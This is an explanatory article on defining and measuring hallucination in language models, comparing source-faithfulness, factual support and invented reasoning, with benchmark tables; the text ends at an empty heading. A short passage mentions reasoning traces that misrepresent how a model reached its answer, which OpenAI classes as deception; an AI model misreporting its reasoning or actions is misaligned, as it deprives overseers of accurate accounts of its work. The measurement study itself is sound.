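# Three ways of measuring hallucination in language models: content absent from the source, claims no outside source supports, and invented reasoning

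## What hallucination means and what a measurement has to fix

A language model hallucination is output that reads fluently but lacks support. Researchers define support differently. Those who study summaries compare the output with the document in the prompt. Those who study question answering compare it with facts about the world, and a newer line of work examines the steps a model writes before it answers. All of them report a "hallucination rate", so two such rates may measure different things.

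### How a model produces text

A language model builds text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and selects one. It learns these probabilities in training, which begins with predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. That text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI notes in a passage that Abbott quotes in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*. A false sentence can therefore be as likely a continuation as a true one. An early mistake also tends to spread. In *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Brunello (2026) uses the term "snowballing" for cases where one badly chosen token compromises the whole sequence, because the later tokens keep the text fluent around the mistake.

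The model can draw on information in the prompt, which may include a document, and on information stored during training in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Many current models write a long preliminary text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company trains its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The model generates the trace token by token, just as it generates the answer, so the trace can contain false statements for the same reasons. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the trace records how the model arrived at its answer.

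### From translation to false statements in general

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a perception-like experience without an external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection to the term, that a language model does not misperceive anything because it is indifferent to truth. The term remains in use despite such criticism.

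Brunello credits machine translation researchers with the first use of "hallucination", for output that was fluent in the target language but detached from the source sentence. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the term for translations "completely untethered from the source material" and described a method for provoking them. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) distinguishes hallucinations under perturbation, in which a small change to the input sentence drastically changes the translation, from natural hallucinations, which occur on unaltered sentences. Typical perturbations are misspellings and capitalisation errors, according to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023). Natural hallucinations are rare and include translations with little or no relation to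 the source and translations that keep repeating a phrase. A tester can recognise either kind from the sentences and their translations alone, without checking facts about the world.

Work on summarisation also compares the output with the input, but uses a lower threshold for hallucination. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the input document does not support, even if the span is true. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document count as supported. One article in their data described Zac Goldsmith's entry into the race for mayor of London, and a system's summary placed the election in 2016. The year was right, but the article did not mention it, so "2016" was a hallucination.

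Once people began to ask chatbots open questions, many prompts contained no document to check the answer against. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still defined hallucinated content as "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that, in practice, the survey and many later works extended "source" to include knowledge bases and general knowledge of the world. Other writers left the source out of their definitions. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, write of "false but plausible-sounding text", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that the model must give the untrue answer confidently.

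The older senses stayed in use alongside the new one. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for papers that define the term and found no consistent usage. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 audit of 103 publications on language processing, combined with a survey of 171 practitioners. Together they showed that definitions drifted and that what researchers mean by the word differs from what affected users experience.

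### A reference, a view and a rule for conflicts

Liu and colleagues open with a prompt that states "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the prompt, but a researcher in open-domain question answering, where the model answers from general knowledge, might not, because the reply is true.

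Their remedy is to make anyone who uses the word state three things first. One is the reference, which they call the reference world model *W*: whatever the evaluator takes as true for the task. Another is the view *V*, the part of that reference available to the model when it answers. The last is a conflict policy *P*, a rule for which information wins when two pieces disagree. The evaluator then splits the output into atomic claims, short statements that carry one fact each, and assigns every claim *c* made in response to an input *x* a truth value:

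*T*(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

The output hallucinates if and only if at least one of its claims comes out false.

The definition explains both verdicts in the Holmes case. If the reference is the passage, and the passage overrides everything else, then "Holmes has no real address" is false and the reply is a hallucination. ("Holmes is a fictional character" is unknown rather than false, since the passage does not mention it.) If the reference is the real world, both claims are true. The opposite reply, that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is true according to the passage but false as a statement about a real resident of London.

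*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news text that wrongly calls Taylor Swift's album *1989* "*1988*". A summary that copies the error is faithful to the source but factually wrong. Silently correcting the title makes the summary accurate but unfaithful. A summary that names the album therefore can't pass both tests, so either the summary has to leave the title out or the evaluator has to say which test takes priority.

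The view matters most when it is empty. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model with no documents gives Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. The answer is still a hallucination, because the reference exists whether or not the model has access to it. Supplying a document with the right name would change the view but not the reference.

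Liu and colleagues say their definition covers all earlier ones, but it has difficulty doing so because it counts only false claims as hallucinations. In one example, a model invents a population of two million for Freedonia, a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. Liu and colleagues mark that claim "unknown", so it is not a hallucination under their definition. The "2016" in the Goldsmith summary would not count either, although Maynez and colleagues count it. An evaluator can restore the older verdict by declaring the document complete, so that anything absent from it is false. Liu and colleagues do describe the source article in their summarisation example as complete, but the verdict then depends heavily on that assumption.

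The proposal has a second difficulty in what it excludes. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word for a wrong internal picture of the world, and they set aside cases in which a model has signs of uncertainty available but has learned to answer confidently anyway. Those cases are central for Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The formal test examines only the claims in the output, so it cannot distinguish these cases from errors caused by a wrong internal picture. For measurement, the formal test is the part of the proposal worth keeping.

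### Four choices behind every rate

The test gives a verdict on a single output. Turning verdicts into a percentage requires choosing the reference and its rule for conflicts, the unit to be judged, the denominator, and the judge.

The unit may be a whole answer, one claim within an answer, or one step in a reasoning trace. Liu and colleagues' rule applies to whole outputs, so an answer with one false claim among twenty fails just as an answer with twenty false claims does.

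The denominator is the number of items counted, and the main difficulty is how to count abstentions, which are responses that decline to answer or state that the model does not know. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 15 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 15% of questions or 25% of attempted answers. A second model that answers all 100 and gets 20 wrong has a rate of 20% on either measure, so it looks worse than the first model per question but better per attempted answer.

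The judge decides whether an item is a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues trained human annotators and collected three judgements on every pair of document and summary. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Such graders also make mistakes, and in the same card OpenAI attributes some apparent failures on its jailbreak and image tests to the grader. Liu and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by using artificial worlds. Given a chess position, for example, a program can work out from the board and the rules whether "White can capture the queen in one move" is true. The model's free text still has to be split into claims before the program can check them.

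### From claims to answers

The choice of unit alone can move a rate by an order of magnitude. Take answers of 20 claims each, with 1% of all claims false, and assume that errors fall independently of one another. The chance that an answer contains no error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 0.82. So

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

and about 18% of the answers contain at least one false claim. At 100 claims per answer the figure is 63%.

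Treating errors as independent is a strong assumption. Among 1,000 answers with 20 claims each, a 1% error rate means 200 errors. If the errors all fall in ten answers where every claim is wrong, only 1% of answers are affected. If each error falls in a different answer, 20% are. The claim-level rate is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it how many answers contain an error.

OpenAI has published both kinds of rate for the same responses. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two GPT-5 models from 2025 with o3 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI lists as their predecessors.

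| Model | Claims that are incorrect | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o when the unit of measurement is the claim (by 0.2 percentage points) and slightly worse when it is the response (by 1.4 points). These gaps are too small to be strong evidence that either model is better, but they show that changing the unit can reverse a ranking.

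The figures are also far from what independent errors would produce. A gpt-5-thinking response contains about 7.5 claims on average. If 4.5% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, close to 29% of responses of that length would contain an error, but the chart shows 4.8%. Part of the difference must come from the response-level count including only "major" errors. Some of the rest may come from errors clustering in a few bad responses, but the published numbers are not enough to separate the two effects. When the underlying verdicts are available, researchers should compute each rate from them rather than convert one rate into the other by formula.

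### Two meanings of "extrinsic"

Much of the literature divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. In Maynez and colleagues' work on summaries, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", but the article presents Khan as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, such as "2016". In later usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one cannot be verified from the source and may well be true.

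*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changes what the output is checked against. It defines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the prompt, including content the prompt doesn't support. Under these definitions, "2016" becomes intrinsic, and it is not extrinsic if the training data contained the date.

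Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factual error. In their example, a model with training data ending in September 2023 names the Tokyo Games as the most recent Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, because the Paris Games have taken place, but by their account it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. A model hallucinates if it describes a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong. The distinction is useful because a model could avoid inventing the bookshop by declining to answer, but would need newer information to correct its answer about the Olympics. It is hard to apply because evaluators can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore draw questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models trained on, and ask about invented things to test how models handle subjects outside their training data.

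One group uses "extrinsic" to mean "not verifiable from the source text", and another uses it to mean "not supported by the training data". The sections below avoid the word where possible and state what the output is checked against.

### The three notions

A closed-domain hallucination is content in an answer that is not in the source text, even if that content is true. The source text is the document supplied in the prompt for the model to rely on. An uncorroborated claim is a statement about the world that the judge finds no support for in outside sources such as Wikipedia, a web search or an answer key. It may be false or merely unconfirmed. Invented reasoning consists of steps in a reasoning trace that are false or unsupported, or that misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

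Brunello gives a small example of a false step. Nick has 10 apples, sells 4, eats half of the rest and buys 2 more. The model's written reasoning correctly computes that 3 apples remain after he eats, but the next sentence gives the number as 6, and the final answer is 8 instead of 5. Misreporting is harder to catch because every sentence in the trace may be true. OpenAI classifies some of it separately as "deception", which covers responses that misrepresent the model's internal reasoning or actions, so a model's published hallucination rate may leave out such cases.

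## Content that is not in the source text

### The definition

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes closed-domain tasks as those where "the output should not contain information that is not present in the input", such as summarising a text or answering questions from a supplied passage. The paper uses the term "hallucination" for a model making up information on such a task.

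OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a fuller definition in a footnote. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model is told to use only the information in a given context but "makes up extra information that was not in that context". The footnote's example is a summary that includes information missing from the article. An open-domain hallucination is false information about the world that the model states confidently and without reference to any particular input.

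An answer is therefore a closed-domain hallucination if the user restricted the model to the text and the answer contains something the text does not. Only the open-domain definition requires the content to be false. The words "makes up" leave some doubt about this, since a model that recalls a correct date from its training has not made it up in the ordinary sense. The footnote's example is a better guide than that phrase, because a judge can check whether a date is in the article but not where the model got it.

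If a user attaches an article and asks what has happened since, an answer that goes beyond the article is not a closed-domain hallucination, because the user has not restricted the model to it. Ouyang and colleagues gave the people who judged their models a similar pair of cases. A model asked to write a polite reply to an email should not invent the news that the sender is busy now but free next weekend, though it may invent the circumstances when asked to write to Socrates.

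An answer can also go beyond the text even when every name in it comes from the text. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *FaithBench*, a collection of human-labeled summaries. The source passage contains two unrelated facts: "Hourglass" is a song by the electronic duo Disclosure, and *Hourglass* is James Taylor's fourteenth studio album. GPT-4o's summary put the song on the album, a connection that is not in the passage.

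### How InstructGPT's labellers counted it

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained to follow instructions, using example answers written by people and people's rankings of the model's own answers. They hired about 40 contractors to produce this material and evaluate the results. The test prompts came from customers who used OpenAI's models through its API and had no prompts in the training data. For each output, a contractor answered a yes-or-no question about hallucination. Under the written guidance, outputs on tasks like summarisation should not make up details that are missing from the input.

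On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT had a hallucination rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Each output was judged as a whole against the customer's input, and the rate is the percentage of all outputs on these tasks that contained a hallucination.

Both models are several generations old, so these figures are out of date. They also rest on a small part of what customers sent. Summarisation, closed question answering and information extraction made up about 9% of the prompts in the dataset for which Ouyang and colleagues give a breakdown. Because the data were limited, the main comparison pools models of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. The researchers also warn that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

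A larger problem is that they used the closed-domain rate as one of two measures of whether the models' statements about the world were true. The rate rises when a model adds something true, and it doesn't change when a model copies a false claim from the customer's document. They acknowledge that their measures capture only a small part of truthfulness.

OpenAI evaluated hallucination in GPT-4 using both human judges and GPT-4 itself as an automatic judge. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. These differences do not show how often either model hallucinates.

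### Five hundred BBC articles

A yes-or-no verdict on an output does not show how much of the added content is true. Maynez and colleagues had studied this two years before InstructGPT. They randomly chose 500 articles from the test set of XSum, a dataset that pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Four summarisation systems each wrote a sentence for every article, and the BBC journalist's own sentence was the fifth summary. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked the words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if it had at least one word that all three had marked.

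By this rule, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these were additions, with 63% to 72% of the summaries containing words that had no basis in the article and 17% to 20% misusing material that was there. Requiring unanimity probably kept the rates down. The published rates average 77%, but 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries (93%) went on to the next stage because they contained at least one marked hallucination.

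In that next stage, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the hallucinated summaries were true. They accepted a summary only if they found support for everything in it. All three annotators accepted 11% of the hallucinated summaries from the best of the four systems and 3% from the worst. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the additions were erroneous.

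That conclusion is too strong, because the annotators judged whole summaries. One system left out of the human study correctly supplied the year 2016 for the London mayoral election but attributed the bid to a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. That summary would fail as a whole, although one of its additions is true. The annotators also failed any summary containing something they could not confirm. The share of individual additions that were true may therefore have been much higher than 11%.

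The journalists' sentences had a closed-domain hallucination rate of 77%, about the same as the software's. The journalists wrote them to introduce the articles, and they often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these sentences were true and so did not check them. If they were right, the closed-domain rate does not distinguish the journalists' additions, which were true, from the software's hallucinated summaries, few of which were.

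### Hard cases

Adding a true fact that the source omits is a closed-domain hallucination, even if every reader knows the fact. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States but never connects them. They count a journalist's phrase "President Obama" as a hallucination because the connection is not in the article.

Unlike Maynez and colleagues, Bao and colleagues sometimes count safe inferences as hallucinations. In one of their examples, a passage reports that 23% of students at the University of Mississippi belong to minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations. Bao and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer that the student body is diverse, but call that statement a hallucination because the passage does not assess diversity. They are unsure how to classify a summary that describes a train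 as "almost 3 hours" late when the source gives the delay as 2 hours 45 minutes.

A workable test is whether the statement must be true whenever the document is true. The train example passes because the summary only rounds the number. "Diverse" does not quite pass because it depends on a standard the passage does not supply. "President Obama" fails because it depends on an outside fact.

Bao and colleagues count a correction as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. If a passage states that water has a smell, they treat "water is odorless" as a hallucination, and they tell their annotators not to confuse "faithful" with "factual". This rule is useful because a model's corrections can be wrong. One of their passages describes Brad Wilk, the drummer of Rage Against the Machine, and then, in an unrelated sentence, a German heavy metal band called Rage. The summary by Mistral-7B,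 a small model, stated that the passage was incorrect to call Rage a German band, but the passage was right about both bands. When a source seems wrong, a model can summarize it faithfully and put the possible error in a separate note. The note still goes beyond the source, but the reader can see that it does.

A change of emphasis sometimes turns a supported statement into an unsupported one. Bao and colleagues count "The Earth was flat" as a clear hallucination when the source reads "The Earth was believed flat". They are less certain about a summary with the police "currently conducting" inquiries into a road crash when the article reports only that the police said inquiries were ongoing. Other changes of emphasis add no content. A summary may open with a minor point or omit an important reservation while each of its sentences still matches the document. Such a summary may mislead the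 reader, but it contains no closed-domain hallucination, and a judge who looks only for added content will pass it.

The definition gives no clear answer when a source contradicts itself. Suppose a report puts a company's staff at 400 on the first page and at 450 in a table. Either number passes under the rule that Maynez and colleagues use, because the document supports both. Bao and colleagues count content as hallucinated if the passage contradicts it even in part, so either number fails. They removed the many inconsistent passages they found in a trial run, so their results do not settle the question. The safest summary gives both numbers and notes that they differ. If the task calls for a single number, the evaluator needs a rule for which part of the document takes priority, which Liu and colleagues call a conflict policy.

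### Whether true additions should count

The article about Zac Goldsmith does not contain "2016", but people disagree about whether writing it should count against the system.

One reason to count content missing from the source as hallucination, even when it is true, is that the user asked about a specific document. A lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement needs to know what the witness said. If the model adds a true detail from a newspaper, the summary misreports the statement, and the lawyer may think the witness said it.

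Readers also cannot tell which additions are true, because a summary presents them all in the same way. To check a detail, a reader has to search the document, notice that the detail is missing and then look for it elsewhere, which might take longer than reading the document. It would have been unwise to trust the additions made by the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested. Bao and colleagues found that models summarizing short passages often added information that was hard to verify even with outside knowledge.

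Maynez and colleagues nevertheless consider hallucinations acceptable if they make for better summaries that are true according to the document and the relevant background knowledge. People naturally draw on what they already know when they summarise a text. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of that audience. The BBC figures seem to support this view, since a standard looks too strict if three-quarters of journalists' introductions fail it.

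The introductions are weaker evidence than they appear, because the journalists wrote them to open an article, not to summarize the rest of it. A journalist who has reported a story also has grounds for adding to it, while readers can't be sure that a model does. The point about audiences is stronger, but a user who wants background can ask for it, and then the task is no longer closed-domain.

Much of the dispute is about how to read a request that says only "summarise this". The footnote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* treats a request to summarise an article as closed-domain, while Maynez and colleagues would let the model add true background. The strict reading is the safer default because readers can ask for missing background, but those who wanted only the document may never notice what the model added.

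The case for counting true additions will weaken if models improve until nearly everything they add is true, though the lawyer would still have a complaint. The broad count is also more useful for measurement, provided that evaluators label the true additions separately so that anyone who wants to tolerate them can subtract them.

### Benign, questionable and unwanted

The published version of *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that allow this subtraction. A benign hallucination is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. An example is the statement that Tesla makes the Model S, when the passage mentions only the price of "Tesla's Model S". A questionable case is one where people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination, like the late train. Every other clear hallucination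 is unwanted. Unwanted hallucinations are intrinsic if the passage contradicts them, and extrinsic if they are not factual and the passage neither supports them nor allows a reader to infer them.

This makes "extrinsic" narrower than it is for Maynez and colleagues, because the true addition "2016" would be benign under the *FaithBench* definitions. The boundary is hard to apply in practice. One passage in the 2024 preprint reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere as of 22 February 2020. A summary that called them cases "of the disease" was labelled extrinsic because the passage never mentions a disease, even though the addition is true. But a summary that called *Finding Dory* a film was labelled benign, although the passage named only its directors and writers.

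The passages came from the hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, the company behind the study. Some were designed to mislead, for instance by joining texts about two people in the same profession. Ten models from eight families, mostly the smaller versions, summarised each passage. Bao and colleagues then ran five automatic detectors and selected passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They reasoned that software can already catch the obvious cases, so human effort is more useful on the rest. After they removed faulty passages, 75 remained, with 750 summaries.

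Eleven people annotated the summaries. Most were specialists in detecting hallucinations, and about half were graduate students and the rest machine learning engineers. At least two annotators read each summary, marked and labeled every suspect span, and noted their reasons. Each summary was then given the worst label of any of its spans, with questionable ranked worse than benign.

Annotators agreed well on clear cases and less well on others. Bao and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 for separating unwanted hallucinations from fully consistent summaries. It fell to 0.679 when benign cases formed a third class, and to 0.582 when the classes were unwanted, questionable, and everything milder. The preprint instead describes the 0.679 as a two-way comparison that merges benign with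 consistent. All these figures were measured after the annotators held a round of discussion. When they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, so even specialists miss hallucinations or disagree about them at first.

The table gives the percentage of each model's 75 summaries that count as hallucinated under three rules.

| Model | All three labels | Without benign | Unwanted only |
|---|---|---|---|
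| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.3 | 53.3 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 53.3 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.0 | 54.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 69.3 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 80.0 | 74.7 | 65.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 82.7 | 61.3 | 48.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.0 | 77.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | 78.7 | 73.3 |
| Command-R | 92.0 | 84.0 | 68.0 |

The rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the passages, and Bao and colleagues warn that the rates and rankings may not hold for summaries in general. Most automatic detectors did little better than chance on the same summaries.

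Averaged over the ten models, the rate falls from 77% to 67% when benign cases are excluded, and to 57% when questionable ones are excluded too. Claude-3.5-Sonnet changes most. The worst label was benign in 16 of its 75 summaries, and it moves from seventh place under the broadest rule to joint third under the narrowest. GPT-4o also replaces GPT-3.5-Turbo in first place, but they are only four summaries apart under one rule and three under the other, too few to show that either model is better.

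## Scoring summaries automatically, and the rates reported

Eleven annotators labelled the 750 summaries in *FaithBench*. Ranking a hundred models on several thousand articles requires checking hundreds of thousands of summaries, so public leaderboards use software to check them. The hallucination rates they report therefore depend on the software's accuracy as well as on the models.

### Vectara's procedure

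Vectara has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023 and relaunched it in November 2025. *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* describes how models are scored. Vectara gives the model an article and asks for a summary. Its detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares the summary with the article and produces a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more faithful summaries. Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that are hallucinated.

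Under the prompt, the model must use only the information in the passage, make no inferences and not draw on its internal knowledge. The summary may not exceed 20% of the original's length. If the model cannot summarise the passage, for instance because the text is unreadable, it must reply "I am unable to summarize this text." These rules make the task closed-domain, so a fact from outside the passage is an error even if it is true. Maynez and colleagues used a less strict rule that allowed inferences.

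Vectara calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles the model summarised, so refusals do not count towards it. Vectara separately reports the share of articles the model summarised, called the answer rate, and the average length of the summaries. HHEM gives one verdict per summary, however many errors the summary contains.

Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both to customers. The company therefore has a commercial interest in readers believing that hallucinations are common and that its detector finds them. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, because Vectara keeps the articles secret to stop developers from fitting their models to them. *hallucination-leaderboard*, a description of the project by the software agency DEV.co, identifies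 the detector as HHEM-2.3, a closed-source commercial model. Anyone can download an open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, but its results may differ from the published ones.

### The old articles and the new ones

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 short articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail. Their median length was about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Nearly all of these researchers worked at Vectara. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents that a search has found.)

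By 2025 the best models were close to zero on this set. These are six of the top entries in Vectara's table of 12 August 2025:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntGroup Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% | 86.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-001 | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Pro-Exp | 0.8% | 99.7% | 61.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 100.0% | 79.5 |
| Vectara Mockingbird-2-Echo | 0.9% | 100.0% | 74.0 |
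| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73.2 |

The first model and the fifth, which is Vectara's own, differ by only about three summaries on 1,000 articles. Such small differences don't support a ranking.

Because the hallucination rate counts only the articles a model summarises, declining some articles can lower it. Kimi K2 hallucinated in about 10 of the roughly 895 articles it summarised, a rate of 1.1%. If it had also summarised the other 105 and hallucinated in one in ten of them, its rate would have been about 2%. The effect could be larger, since models may well decline the articles that are hardest to summarise.

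The new set has 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance, sport and technology. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. Its example of a highly complex text is a page from a chip manual explaining how the voltages on sixteen pins determine how a device starts up, and its example of a simple text is a news article about panic attacks.

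Rates at the relaunch were much higher than on the old set. Among models that summarised at least 95% of the articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara has since added newer models, and DEV.co dates the project's last update to 11 May 2026.

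Vectara attributes the increase to longer and harder articles, and within the new set the rate rises with length and complexity. But the company also rewrote the prompt, and the detector seems to have changed from HHEM-2.1 to a later version, so the difference between a model's old and new rates does not measure the effect of the articles alone.

Long articles may have higher hallucination rates partly because their summaries are longer. According to DEV.co, the articles range from 50 to 24,000 words. Under the 20% limit, a 50-word article allows a 10-word summary, while a 24,000-word article allows 4,800 words. A model that makes the same number of errors per sentence on every article will have a higher share of summaries with hallucinations on long articles because it writes more. An evaluator would have to count errors per sentence or per claim to find out whether models also make more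 errors for the same amount of text when the article is long.

### How often detectors are right

Researchers test a detector on summaries that people have already labelled. Tamber and colleagues used four collections of these summaries. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries the detector catches (its sensitivity) and the share of faithful summaries it passes (its specificity). A detector that guesses at random or passes every summary would score 50%.

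The table shows some of their results for detectors that judge each summary as a whole. AggreFact contains summaries by models that predate ChatGPT, while RAGTruth and TofuEval contain summaries by later language models. The TofuEval source texts used here are records of meetings.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
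| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high as judge | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

HHEM has 110 million parameters, against 7 billion for Bespoke-MiniCheck, and its results are respectable for its size. On *FaithBench*, though, it is barely better than guessing. That result is somewhat unfair, because Bao and colleagues used HHEM as one of the detectors for choosing difficult passages. Its score on *FaithBench* rises to 66.7% when another model first splits each summary into claims, but its average over all four collections hardly changes.

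These figures are for the open version of HHEM. Vectara's commercial detector may be more accurate, but readers need to know the detector's sensitivity and specificity on the new articles to judge how far to trust the leaderboard. The old leaderboard offers some indirect evidence. Tamber and colleagues compared its ranking with the human labels in *FaithBench* and found that 16 of the 45 pairs of models were in the opposite order.

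### FaithJudge: a judge with worked examples

Tamber and colleagues propose a different judge, FaithJudge. This language model receives an article, the summary to be judged, and other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. Each of these examples includes the marked words, the relevant part of the source and the annotators' labels. The examples show which mistakes other models made with this article and what annotators counted as a hallucination.

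In a test on *FaithBench*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high served as the judge. It was given nine of a passage's ten summaries with labels and asked about the tenth. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, a sensitivity of 81%, and cleared 176 of the 203 fully consistent ones, a specificity of 87%. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 68.8% for the best detector without such examples. With more examples, sensitivity rose and specificity fell slightly.

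FaithJudge is less reliable on the two milder labels, benign and questionable. It flagged 34 of the 84 summaries with benign hallucinations (true additions) and 38 of the 67 with questionable ones. A true addition has about a 40% chance of counting against a model, so the rate matches neither the broad nor the narrow definition of hallucination. Vectara's prompt at least makes clear that every addition should count.

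The method also needs human labels for every article it uses, so it is hard to extend to new documents. For the same reason, FaithJudge's own leaderboard covers only 511 tasks. Of these, 72 are *FaithBench* passages and 439 are tasks from RAGTruth, in which models summarise articles, answer questions from supplied passages or describe a business from structured data. Some results from 2025 follow, with the number of tasks in each column heading.

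| Model | All (511) | FaithBench summaries (72) | RAGTruth summaries (150) | Questions (139) | Business descriptions (150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.6% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 10.2% | 29.2% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| o3-mini-high | 12.5% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 16.1% | 38.9% | 14.7% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
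| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4% | 44.4% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% on Vectara's old leaderboard and 29.2% on the *FaithBench* passages, which come from that leaderboard. The rates differ because the passages were selected to be hard and because the judge changed. Tamber and colleagues also selected among the RAGTruth tasks, dropping every task on which no model had hallucinated in the original study. The overall rate also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B is not far behind the other models on article summaries, but it hallucinates in more than half of the business descriptions.

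### Several judges at once

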